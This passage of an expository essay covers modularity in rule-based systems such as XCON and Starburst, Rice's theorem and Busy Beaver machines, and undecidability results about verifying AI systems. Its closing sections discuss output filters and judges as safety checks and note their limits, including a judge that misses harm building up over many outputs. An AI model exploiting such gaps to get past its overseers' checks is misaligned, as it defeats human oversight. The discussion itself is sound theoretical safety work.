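McDermott's shorter 1980 paper, also titled *R1*, calls each rule a "more or less autonomous piece of knowledge". In other words, it claims that rules are *modular*, meaning that programmers can add, remove or change one without reworking the others.

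The best evidence for the claim comes from two features that DEC requested after XCON was in use. One let the program configure an incomplete order without adding the missing parts, and the other let it follow special instructions for a particular customer. McDermott added both with virtually no change to the existing rules. For the customer instructions, the new rules detected when an instruction applied and changed the facts in working memory, and the old rules then worked from the changed facts. The new rules were useful because they changed what the old rules did without changing their text.

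Because XCON had grown piece by piece, by 1980 it contained redundant rules and roundabout ways of doing simple things. McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months rewriting it, cutting it from about 750 rules to 500 while adding some capabilities. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge this way tends to produce a convoluted rule base that is harder for people to understand, and he expected XCON to need at least one more rewrite.

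XCON was back to about 850 rules by the end of that year. It had reached 2,500 by 1984, when Polit, who worked at DEC, described the company's experience in *R1 And Beyond*. He recalled that DEC's maintenance group had needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

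The rate of change is weak evidence against modularity, because DEC's products kept changing and any program that configured them would have had to change too. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues reported in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993) that some AT&T telephone equipment changed at nearly the same rate. The growing difficulty of each change is stronger evidence. A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs, roughly 65 times as many as a set of 772. Contexts let a programmer skip most of these pairs, but only if the programmer knows which rules can interact.

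OPS5 gave little help with this. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) wrote in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that a major difficulty in large rule-based systems is that programmers usually do not specify each rule's function. XCON's rules all had the same if-then form, but some extended a configuration, some gathered information, and others only kept steps in the right order. Deleting a condition that looked unnecessary could remove the only thing that kept two rules in sequence.

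Engineers working on the Hubble Space Telescope had the same problem with another OPS5 program, which turned astronomers' proposals into detailed parameters for scheduling observations. Its main designer had handed it over to a colleague with little experience of the project. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) explains that the files grouped rules by purpose, so a maintainer who needed a new rule could easily find similar ones to copy. The hard part was finding out what else the new rule would affect.

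They proposed drawing a network with an arrow from one rule to another whenever the first could create a fact that the second tests for. If a new rule deleted facts of some kind, a maintainer could follow the arrows to every other rule that needs those facts. They had not yet built the tool and acknowledged that it would show only possible effects, since the actual ones depend on the data.

### What RIME made explicit

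DEC responded with a new rule language and programming method, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"). In RIME, programmers assign each rule to a named part of the task and to a specific step in solving it, such as proposing possible actions, eliminating some of them, choosing one or carrying it out. In OPS5, they had controlled the order of these steps indirectly, through extra conditions and conflict resolution. DEC also divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialize, because the product knowledge had become too complex for one person.

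It is unclear whether RIME made XCON easier to maintain. Soloway and colleagues assessed only its potential to do so, while DEC was still writing the new version. Bachant (1988) presented RIME as a method that helps engineers design expert systems and as preliminary work toward a tool for acquiring knowledge. Wright and colleagues later wrote that DEC had needed special techniques to make maintenance easier and cheaper, but gave no figures for any savings. A convincing test would make the same changes to both versions and compare the time taken and the errors made.

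Yen and colleagues tried a similar remedy in their system, CLASP. For each kind of operation, the programmer states how the program should choose among the applicable methods, for example by taking the most specific one or by using all of them. They argued that this makes rules more predictable than a conflict resolution strategy built into the language does, but they supported this with a small example rather than a trial with maintainers.

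One of their examples also shows that it can be hard to judge by eye which method is more specific. One method applies to a person with a child who is a college graduate and owns a car. Another applies to a "successful father" with a daughter who owns a car. The second is more specific only because a separate definition makes a successful father someone whose children are all college graduates. If a programmer changed that definition, the program might choose a different method without any change to the text of either method.

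### Starburst's three properties

Starburst was a research database at IBM's Almaden laboratory. Widom and Finkelstein had proposed adding production rules to databases, with each rule responding to a whole set of changes at once. A Starburst rule specifies the kind of change that triggers it, an optional condition, and an action. The action may change the data again and trigger more rules. *An overview of production rules in database systems* (Hanson and Widom, 1993) lists uses such as enforcing constraints on the data and keeping calculated values up to date.

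Alexander Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein published a static analysis for Starburst's rules in 1992 and an expanded version in 1995. They were blunt about the need for it. In a passage that Ludäscher and Lausen (1998), in *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules*, quote, they warned that rule processing "can become a nightmare for the database rule programmer". Their analysis concerns three properties, each of which has to hold for every possible database and every change a user might make:

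- *Termination*: the rules eventually stop firing.
- *Confluence*: when several rules are eligible at once, the order in which they fire makes no difference to the final contents of the database.
- *Observable determinism*: that order makes no difference to what users see, including the sequence in which they see it.

To check termination, the analysis builds a *triggering graph*. Each rule is a point, and an arrow runs from one rule to another if the action of the first can trigger the second. If the arrows never form a loop, the rules must terminate. If they do, the rules might not terminate, and the programmer has to examine the loop. For example, suppose a rule responds to any salary change by adding 10 to every salary below 100. It has an arrow to itself, but it stops once every salary has reached 100.

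The analysis checks confluence by looking for pairs of rules that may not *commute*. Two rules commute if firing them in either order leaves the same data and the same rules waiting to fire. The analysis compares the tables and columns that each rule reads and writes, and reports a pair if one rule can trigger the other, cancel the change that triggered the other, or alter data that the other reads. It also reports a pair if both rules update the same column, or if one inserts rows that the other may update or delete. If the rules terminate and every pair commutes, the set is confluent.

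The programmer can also give one rule priority over another, and then that pair need not commute. Priorities complicate the check for the remaining pairs, because either rule in a pair may trigger a high-priority rule that fires before the other. The analysis therefore has to compare these triggered rules as well.

### Two rules and one salary

Suppose a change in an employee's performance rating triggers two rules. Bonus sets the employee's bonus to 10 percent of salary, and Double doubles the salary. Neither has priority, and the salary starts at 100.

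| Order | After the first rule | After the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, then Double | salary 100, bonus 10 | salary 200, bonus 10 |
| Double, then Bonus | salary 200, bonus not yet set | salary 200, bonus 20 |

Each rule is clear, but the two rules together don't determine whether the bonus will be 10 or 20. The triggering graph has no arrows because neither rule changes a rating, so the rules must terminate. They do not commute, because Double changes the salary that Bonus reads. The analysis identifies this pair but cannot determine which bonus the company wants. If the company wants 20, the programmer can give Double priority.

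Observable determinism holds here even though confluence fails, because neither rule displays anything and users see the same thing in either order. Confluence can also hold without observable determinism. Two rules that only display messages leave the same data in either order, but the messages may appear in a different sequence. Aiken and colleagues used their confluence check to test for observable determinism. They treated each visible action as an entry in an imaginary log, then tested whether the order of the rules could affect the log.

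Suppose the programmer leaves the priorities alone but changes Bonus so that it also responds to salary changes. If Bonus goes first, it sets the bonus to 10. Double then raises the salary and triggers Bonus again, which sets the bonus to 20. If Double goes first, Bonus sets the bonus to 20 straight away. Both orders now end with a bonus of 20, so the two rules are confluent, but the analysis still reports them because Double triggers Bonus and changes data that Bonus reads.

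This is a false alarm. Because the analysis is sound, it reports every pair it cannot clear, and the programmer has to investigate each report. If most reports are false, programmers may start dismissing them without looking.

### Reducing the false alarms

The early analysis raised many unnecessary alarms because it compared only the columns that rules used. Baralis and Widom, in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* (1994), took the values into account as well. They used rules for bank accounts, including these three:

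- *bad-account*: if an account has a balance below 500 and an interest rate above zero, set the rate to zero.
- *raise-rate*: if an account's rate is above 1 percent and below 2 percent, raise it to 2 percent.
- *SF-bonus*: if more than 1,000 customers live in San Francisco, add one percentage point to the rate on their accounts with balances above 5,000 and rates below 3 percent.

All three rules read and write the interest rate, so the older method reports every pair. The newer method writes conditions and actions in relational algebra, a mathematical notation for database queries. It traces the change one rule makes step by step through the other rule's condition to work out whether that change could add, remove or alter any matching data. It discards a possible effect when the requirements contradict each other. For *bad-account* and *SF-bonus* to touch the same account, its balance would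 have to be both below 500 and above 5,000, so the method establishes that these two rules commute.

It improves the termination check in the same way. The older method finds a possible loop between *bad-account* and *raise-rate* because each changes a rate that the other tests. The newer method takes into account that *bad-account* sets rates to zero and so can never produce a rate between 1 and 2 percent. That removes one of the two arrows, which breaks the loop.

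The method does not remove every false alarm, even for these rules:

| Pair | 1992 test for confluence | 1994 test for confluence | Does the order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bad-account* and *SF-bonus* | reported | cleared | no |
| *bad-account* and *raise-rate* | reported | reported | no |
| *raise-rate* and *SF-bonus* | reported | reported | yes |

If an account has a balance of 300 and a rate of 1.5 percent, its rate ends at zero whether *bad-account* or *raise-rate* runs first. The method still reports the pair, because each rule can affect whether the other applies.

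The alarm for *raise-rate* and *SF-bonus* is justified, because the final interest rate can depend on which rule runs first, and neither rule specifies the order. For example, a San Francisco account might have a balance of 6,000 and a rate of 1.5 percent. If *raise-rate* runs first, it raises the rate to 2 percent, and *SF-bonus* then raises it to 3. If *SF-bonus* runs first, it raises the rate to 2.5 percent, and *raise-rate* no longer applies.

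More precise analysis can remove further false alarms, but not all of them. Recognizing every contradiction in the algebra is undecidable, so the method has to assume that an interaction is possible whenever it cannot rule one out.

### Are rules modular?

The rules in XCON and Starburst are modular only as text. A programmer can add a rule without editing any other, which made XCON quick to extend. But a rule's effect depends on the other rules in the set. The regulator rule changed the point at which General fired, and adding Double to a database whose only rule was Bonus could change the bonus from 10 to 20.

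XCON relied on this dependence on order. Starburst's test would correctly report that General and Special do not commute. If General fires first, it uses up the power supply and the cabinet gets no regulator. XCON produced the correct cabinet because its conflict resolution strategy always chose Special over General. Aiken and colleagues treated a result that depends on order as a possible mistake, while McDermott treated it as a convenient way to handle exceptions. Either approach can work, but under McDermott's a reader has to know the order to understand what a rule contributes.

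Rule sets therefore vary in modularity, which people can investigate. McDermott's report that side effects were rare is credible for a program of 772 rules in small contexts, written largely by one person. DEC's later difficulties do not contradict it, since XCON had by then grown to eight times that size and many people had worked on it. Those difficulties also do not show that a conventional program would have been easier to maintain, because DEC had never managed to build one that worked. But they show that a programmer cannot assume a change is local just because it involves only one rule. Starburst's analysis can establish that two rules do not interfere, which is much stronger evidence of their independence than their being written separately.

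Wright and colleagues described valid products in PROSE, AT&T's configurator, mainly through constraints instead of instructions for assembling them. For example, two kinds of circuit pack share seven slots on one type of equipment shelf, so the shelf can hold at most seven of these packs in total. This limit holds regardless of the order in which the program considers its constraints. Adding another constraint may rule out more configurations, but it can never make a shelf with eight such packs valid, whereas adding Special to XCON changed what General did. Wright and colleagues reported that changes were quick and that the system caught many inconsistencies automatically, though they had no direct comparison with a production system. Such constraints make some properties of every configuration easy to predict, but they do not determine which valid configuration the program will produce.

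## Small Turing machines and Rice's theorem

People cannot always foresee what a Turing machine will do, even when its rules fit on a few lines. This is true even though the machine, unlike Deep Blue, does no searching and, unlike XCON, needs no control strategy, because two of its rules never apply at once.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person working out the digits of a number to a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal conditions, which textbooks now call *states*. The machine works on a tape divided into squares and reads one square at a time. Its state and the symbol in that square determine what it writes there, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. This is a complete machine with five states and two symbols:

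| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

It starts in state A on a tape of 0s. In its first four steps it writes four 1s, then turns back and enters state A again. Over the next three steps it moves left through states C and E and erases two of the 1s. Anyone can learn to apply these rules in a few minutes. The machine halts only if it reads a 0 in state E, and nothing in the table shows whether that will ever happen. The machine halts after 47,176,870 steps.

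### The halting problem

The question of whether a given program ever halts on a given input is the *halting problem*. Turing proved a closely related result in 1936 and used it to show that no mechanical method can determine, for every statement of formal logic, whether the statement is provable. The usual textbook proof for halting has four steps:

1. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another's text as its input. Suppose someone has written a program called Checker. It takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether that program would halt on that input.
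2. A programmer can then build Checker into a new program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever. If the answer is no, Contrary halts.
3. The programmer now gives Contrary its own text. If Checker answers that Contrary will halt, Contrary loops forever. If Checker answers that it will loop forever, Contrary halts.
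4. Checker is wrong in both cases, so a program that does what Checker is supposed to do cannot exist.

The halting problem is therefore *undecidable*, meaning no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The proof assumes nothing about how Checker works, so a faster computer or a cleverer programmer would not help. Checker also receives the program's complete text, so the difficulty would remain even if every program were perfectly transparent.

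This limit affects only one of the two answers, however. Anyone who runs a program that halts will see it halt if they wait long enough, but no method recognizes every program that never halts.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this result from halting to almost any question about a program's output. It concerns *semantic properties*, which depend only on which inputs the program halts on and what it outputs for them, not on how its text is written. A property is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

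Rice's theorem states that for every non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can use a program's text to decide correctly, for all programs, whether the program has the property.

Consider the property of never printing 47, which came up earlier with the counter program. Suppose someone has a checker for it that works on every program, and wants to know whether some program Q halts on an input X. They write a new program with two instructions:

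1. Run Q on X and discard the result.
2. Print 47.

The new program prints 47 if Q halts on X, and otherwise never reaches its second instruction. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore also tell us whether Q halts on X, and nobody would have to run the new program, since the checker only reads it. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a program halts, so the checker cannot exist. Mathematicians call this kind of proof a *reduction*, because it shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another that has no solution.

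The same construction works for any non-trivial semantic property. Suppose that Silent, a program that never halts on any input, has the property. Some other program, Example, must lack it. The new program runs Q on X, discards the result, and then runs Example on its own input. If Q halts on X, the new program behaves like Example and lacks the property; otherwise, it behaves like Silent and has the property. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem again. If Silent lacks the property, the proof uses an Example that has it, and the new program has the property only if Q halts on X.

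### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as how many rules it has or whether any rule contains a print instruction. Sometimes the text is enough to predict what the program will do, since a program with no print instruction will never print 47. The theorem also does not cover some questions about how a program runs. To find out whether a program is still going after 1,000 steps on some input, a person can run it for 1,000 steps.

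Rice's theorem is about whether a single method can work for all programs, so it does not imply that any particular program is impossible to understand. For example, the one-sentence argument about divisibility by 3 was enough to settle a semantic property of the counter program.

The proof also needs a language in which the new program can run an arbitrary Q. In a more limited language, the proof fails, and a complete checker may be possible. Cedar, a language for access rules, omits loops partly to make such checking possible. Every real computer is limited too, because its memory is finite. A program with a fixed amount of memory must eventually halt or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself, so a checker could in principle wait to see which. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2,466</sup> possible configurations, so this rarely helps in practice.

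The theorem allows sound checks that sometimes fail to reach a verdict, such as the Starburst analysis. It implies that any sound analysis that always finishes will miss some programs that have the property, but it doesn't establish how many there are or whether anyone would want to write them.

### Why the theorem applies to rule languages

A language is *Turing-complete* if programmers can write every Turing machine in it, and Rice's theorem applies to every such language. Production rules of the kind XCON used are Turing-complete. Working memory can store the machine's state, its position, and the symbol in each square it has visited. The first entry in the table above then becomes a rule: if the state is A, the position is square *n* and square *n* holds 0, change the 0 to 1, the position to *n* + 1 and the state to B. The five-state machine needs one such rule for each entry in its table,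 plus a rule that adds a new square holding 0 whenever the machine moves past the end of the stored tape. This construction works in any language whose rules can test and change facts, fire repeatedly, and add new facts without limit.

Much simpler rule languages are also Turing-complete. An *ordered rewrite system* is a list of rules that each replace one string of symbols with another. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly report by researchers who study small programs, describes a method from that September for converting any Turing machine into such a system, and a proof that two symbols are enough. John Conway's language Fractran is also Turing-complete. A Fractran program is a list of fractions, and its only data is one whole number, as in the counter program. At each step, the program multiplies the number by the first fraction in the list that gives a whole number, and it halts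 when no fraction does.

A particular set of rules in one of these languages may still be easy to analyze. XCON's programmers could have written a Turing machine in OPS5, but they had no reason to, and Rice's theorem gives no information about the 772 rules they wrote.

### The longest-running five-state machine

Researchers have studied the smallest Turing machines one by one to find out how small a program can be and still be hard to predict. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined *S*(*n*) as the largest number of steps taken by any two-symbol, *n*-state machine that eventually halts when started on a tape of 0s. He called this the Busy Beaver game.

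No algorithm can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, anyone could tell whether a machine with *n* states halts by running it for *S*(*n*) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. That would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a tape of 0s. This problem is undecidable, like the general halting problem, because a machine can begin by writing any input it needs.

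People can still work out individual values. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) gives the first five as 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. The machine in the table above, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989, attains the fifth value.

A modern computer can easily run that machine until it halts. Proving that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting took until 2024, because someone had to show that every other one either halts no later or never halts. Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever find a proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, mostly people without academic posts, found one. There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables. Many differ only in the names of their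 states or in rules that the machine never reaches, and leaving out these duplicates reduced the number to 181,385,789.

In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof written for Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Readers who trust Coq only need to read a 121-line file containing the definitions and the final statement. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate nearly all of the proof for a second checker, Lean, and the translation was complete by the end of the month, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

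### Antihydra

With six states, there is at least one machine that people understand very well and still cannot predict. In June 2024 mxdys noticed that its behavior looked random, and another contributor, Racheline, soon found an arithmetic rule that describes it. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives the rule along with the machine's table, which has 11 instructions and one entry for halting. The rule uses a number that starts at 8 and a counter that starts at 0, and repeats these steps:

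1. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter. If it is odd, subtract 1.
2. If the counter is now −1, halt.
3. Add half the number to itself, rounding the half down.

The first ten rounds go as follows:

| Round | Number | Even or odd | Counter afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | even | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | even | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | even | 6 |
| 4 | 27 | odd | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | even | 7 |
| 6 | 60 | even | 9 |
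| 7 | 90 | even | 11 |
| 8 | 135 | odd | 10 |
| 9 | 202 | even | 12 |
| 10 | 303 | odd | 11 |

Antihydra halts only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Of the first ten numbers, seven are even and three are odd.

The first six rounds of the arithmetic rule replace 4,830 steps of the Turing machine, and later rounds replace far more. People have used the rule to follow Antihydra for 2<sup>38</sup> (about 275 billion) rounds, after which the counter was above 137 billion.

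If each number were odd or even with equal probability, the counter would rise by an average of half a point per round. Let *P*(*n*) be the chance that it ever falls from *n* to −1. One round takes it to *n* − 1 or *n* + 2 with equal probability, so *P*(*n*) = ½*P*(*n* − 1) + ½*P*(*n* + 2). Since the chance is 1 at −1 and shrinks toward zero as the counter grows, the solution is *P*(*n*) = *r*<sup>*n*+1</sup>, where *r* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. With the counter above 137 billion, the chance that Antihydra ever halts would be less than 1 in 10<sup>28,000,000,000</sup>.

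Those odds are persuasive, but they are not a proof. The starting value of 8 determines every later number, so the numbers are not random, and nobody has ruled out a stretch with enough odd numbers to bring the counter down to −1. After many rounds the number is very close to a constant times a power of 3/2, so the question is how often such values are odd once rounded. BusyBeaverWiki connects this to Kurt Mahler's long-standing open problem about the fractional parts of the same kind of values. In late October 2026 the wiki still listed Antihydra as unsolved.

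People do not even have a confident guess about whether another six-state machine halts. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimated 3 in 5 chance that it runs forever.

### How long six-state machines can run

Nobody knows *S*(6), but BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, from a machine that mxdys found in June 2025. This was still the best known lower bound in late November 2026. The double arrow stands for *tetration*, or repeated exponentiation, which Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* explains as 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on. For example, 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10<sup>10</sup>, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The bound is a tower of tens whose height is itself a tower of tens, and that second tower is 10↑↑8 tens high.

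No computer could run this machine until it halts. People know that it halts because they proved general formulas for its behavior that each cover a vast number of steps at once.

Blanchard and colleagues predicted that nobody will ever prove the value of *S*(6), partly because doing so would require settling Antihydra. But the main list of undecided machines, which groups equivalent machines together, shrank from 964 on September 8, 2026 to 797 on September 30 and 608 on October 30. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of September's progress to the growing use of AI.

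### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Someone may still find a way to prove whether Antihydra halts. But for some larger machines, mathematicians have proved that the usual axioms of mathematics are not enough to determine whether they halt.

The axioms are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. A theory is *consistent* if its axioms do not lead to a contradiction. A programmer can write a Turing machine that checks every possible proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Proving that this machine never halts amounts to proving that ZF is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that ZF cannot prove its own consistency unless ZF is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the machine runs forever and ZF cannot prove that it does.

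The machine can be small. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented one with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the later records, which reached 748 states within the month and 432 by August 2025. In September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, suggested that AI companies fund efforts to shrink it further. Four new records followed between October 11 and 21, two of them found by people using ChatGPT. The smallest, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states, and Reshetnikov used Claude to write a formal proof for it.

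Part of the reduction in states came from simpler axioms. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), the 230-state record holder of October 19 searches for contradictions in a surprisingly small theory that is consistent exactly when ZF is. A 215-state machine has at most 430 rules, fewer than McDermott's first published version of XCON.

theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that in November someone used GPT-6 Astra to find an even smaller machine, with 192 states, that halts only if a different set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. This result is weaker in one respect, because ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent and therefore that this machine never halts.

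The limit on ZF also depends on the axioms. Carneiro (2026) proved the consistency of ZF from a version of the theory behind Lean in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, and had a computer check the proof. Anyone who accepts the principles behind that proof can conclude that the 215-state machine runs forever. They are then relying on a theory that cannot prove its own consistency, and a programmer could build another machine to search that theory for contradictions.

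### Are the hard machines freaks?

One might reply that machines like Antihydra are freaks, and that a person who inspects ordinary rules will never meet one. The five-state proof is good evidence on this, because it covers every machine of that size. Blanchard and colleagues report how many each method settled:

| Method | Machines settled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running the machine until it halted or provably began to repeat | 175,373,810 | 96.69% |
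| Tracking short strings of symbols on the tape | 6,005,142 | 3.31% |
| Other methods | 6,824 | 0.0038% |
| A separate proof for each machine | 13 | 0.000007% |

The first method also recognizes machines that repeat the same pattern while drifting along the tape. The second looks for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. If it finds such a set, the machine never halts. The argument about divisibility by 3 in the counter program worked the same way, using the set of numbers not divisible by 3.

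The other methods include running 183 machines for longer until they halted. The 13 that needed their own proofs were far harder. One of them begins to repeat only after more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, and the Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

Hard machines are just as rare among those with six states. Of the roughly 33 billion left after removing duplicates, 1,303 (before grouping equivalent ones) were still undecided on October 30, or about one in 25 million. So the reply is right about small machines in general.

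These shares do not carry over to programs that people write, because most small tables loop pointlessly and nobody would write them on purpose. But people do write programs that search for something without knowing whether it exists. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that checks each even number above 2 and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, so predicting whether this machine halts means settling his conjecture, even though the machine's purpose is clear. Still, programmers usually have some reason to expect their programs to finish, which should make ordinary software easier to analyze than a random table.

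A person reading a hard machine's table would also have no reason to suspect that it was hard. Antihydra's table, for example, resembles billions of others. But an auditor who applied the two routine methods to every five-state machine would get a correct answer for 99.996 percent of them and would know which ones were left over. The hard machines matter little if the auditor can reject whatever the methods cannot settle, but much more if someone needs to use one of the machines left over.

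## Proofs that no program can verify every AI system

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the halting problem to AI safety. They asked whether an algorithm could determine, for any program, whether running it would harm people. The proof that none can is the one about printing 47, with a harmful second instruction. To find out whether program Q halts on input X, someone writes this program:

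1. Run Q on X in a simulation where it can't affect anything else, and discard the result.
2. Delete a hospital's patient records.

The new program does harm only if Q halts on X, so an algorithm that recognized every harmful program would solve the halting problem. A reader can understand both instructions and know exactly what harm the program would do, without knowing whether it will ever reach the second instruction.

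Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that Alfonseca's group reached the same result for whether people could contain an AI system, and used Rice's theorem to extend it to every other non-trivial property.

### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues start from the same limit. They assume that a *judge* already exists, a program that takes an AI system's input and output and determines whether the output is acceptable. They show that no verifier can determine, for every AI system, whether the judge would accept all of that system's outputs. Their informal proof uses the same argument as the one about Contrary, applied to an AI system that gives an unacceptable output whenever the verifier approves the system.

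They recommend building safe AI by starting with components that people have proved acceptable and combining them only in ways that keep the result acceptable. This produces an unlimited number of systems, each with a proof, but leaves out many others that are also safe.

Halting is their main example. An ordinary neural network with finitely many layers always finishes, because each layer performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If its input is *L* bits long, an auditor can run it on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and give every output to the judge. This makes the question decidable, but the check is rarely practical. At a billion inputs a second, checking all 100-bit inputs would take about 40 trillion years.

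A filter takes much less work. The system runs as usual, and the judge checks each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to predict what the system will do. If the judge rejects an output, the filter replaces it with a default one that the judge accepts. The guarantee depends on a small part of the system, as it did with Deep Blue's legal moves. A filter would even stop the program that deletes patient records, provided the judge classifies the deletion as harmful, because filtering doesn't require determining in advance whether Q halts.

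Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. A judge that examines one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up over many outputs. They discuss this problem for *agents*, programs that run a language model in a loop. Even if each run of the model halts, the loop may not. They suggest a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps, or a design that always reaches one of a few final states, perhaps 32, which specialists could examine individually.

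They also claim that ensuring a system halts makes its other properties decidable, and they titled the 2025 journal version *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. But halting is not enough if there are infinitely many possible inputs. Consider a program that takes a whole number *n*, runs Q on X for *n* steps, and prints 47 if Q has halted by then and 0 if it has not. The program halts for every *n*, but it prints 47 for some *n* if and only if Q halts on X. Therefore, no algorithm can determine for every program of this kind whether it ever prints 47. The exhaustive check works for the neural network because the network halts and its inputs have a fixed length.

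### Arbitrary programs and purpose-built ones

These theorems rule out a guarantee that a tool will give the right verdict on every program anyone submits, but not a guarantee about one program. The divisibility argument, for example, covers every possible run of the counter program. People often draw a broader conclusion from the theorems. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to automated content moderation, code review and the verification of AI systems, and concludes that their guarantees "can never be total", which is true only of the first kind of guarantee.

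A yes-or-no question about a single program is never undecidable, because either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. People may not know which one is correct without a proof. They may not have a proof, as with Antihydra, or their axioms may be too weak to provide one, as with the 215-state machine and ZF. So every attempt to verify a single program can fail, but Rice's theorem does not identify the programs for which this will happen.

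The chance of meeting such a program depends largely on how people build programs. Engineers who need a secure system usually restrict their methods from the start, because it is far harder to build a system by arbitrary methods and prove it secure afterward.

The Collatz conjecture illustrates the difference. It concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, the numbers are 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Starting from 27, they climb as high as 9,232 and take 111 steps to reach 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured in the 1930s that every starting number leads to 1, and as of 2025 mathematicians had not proved it. John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can settle every problem of this general type.

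If a finished program contains this loop, an auditor who has to prove that the program always halts may have to prove the conjecture first. The programmer could have avoided the problem by adding a counter that ends the loop after 10,000 steps. Proving that the loop halts would then take one sentence. Limiting the input to 64-bit numbers can also help, because people have checked every starting number up to 2<sup>71</sup>. The program would still need room for the larger numbers that come up along the way.

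The theorems of Alfonseca, Melo and their colleagues concern arbitrary programs. The designers of a purpose-built program can choose a structure for which they already know how to prove what they need, or a language in which every program is easy to check, as Cedar's designers did. Either choice excludes some useful programs. It also helps less when an auditor receives a finished program from someone else, though the auditor can still reject any program that nobody can prove safe.

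### Checking all finite systems

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can verify any one fixed finite system, but objects that this guarantee doesn't extend to all finite systems, and that an AI system able to modify itself needs a guarantee covering whichever system it becomes next.

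The argument relies on a theorem about first-order logic that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. In first-order logic, people make statements about objects and the relations between them, using words such as "every", "some", "and" and "not". A *finite structure* is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as dots joined by arrows. Checking whether a statement is true in one finite structure is straightforward, because a person can go through all the objects.

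Some statements are true in every finite structure but not in every infinite one. For example, suppose exactly one arrow leaves each dot and no two arrows end at the same dot. If there are finitely many dots, every dot has an arrow ending at it, because *n* arrows with different endpoints must reach all *n* dots. This fails for the infinite collection 1, 2, 3 and so on with an arrow from each number to the next, since no arrow ends at 1.

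Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita gives the standard proof, which is another reduction from the halting problem:

1. Take any Turing machine, and write a first-order statement that describes a complete record of its run, with the machine's state, its position and the symbols on the tape at each moment.
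2. The statement requires the record to begin with the machine's starting position, to follow the machine's table from each moment to the next, and to include a moment at which the machine halts.
3. If the machine halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the statement is true. If it never halts, there is no such structure.
4. The opposite statement is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that could recognize every statement of this kind would solve the halting problem.

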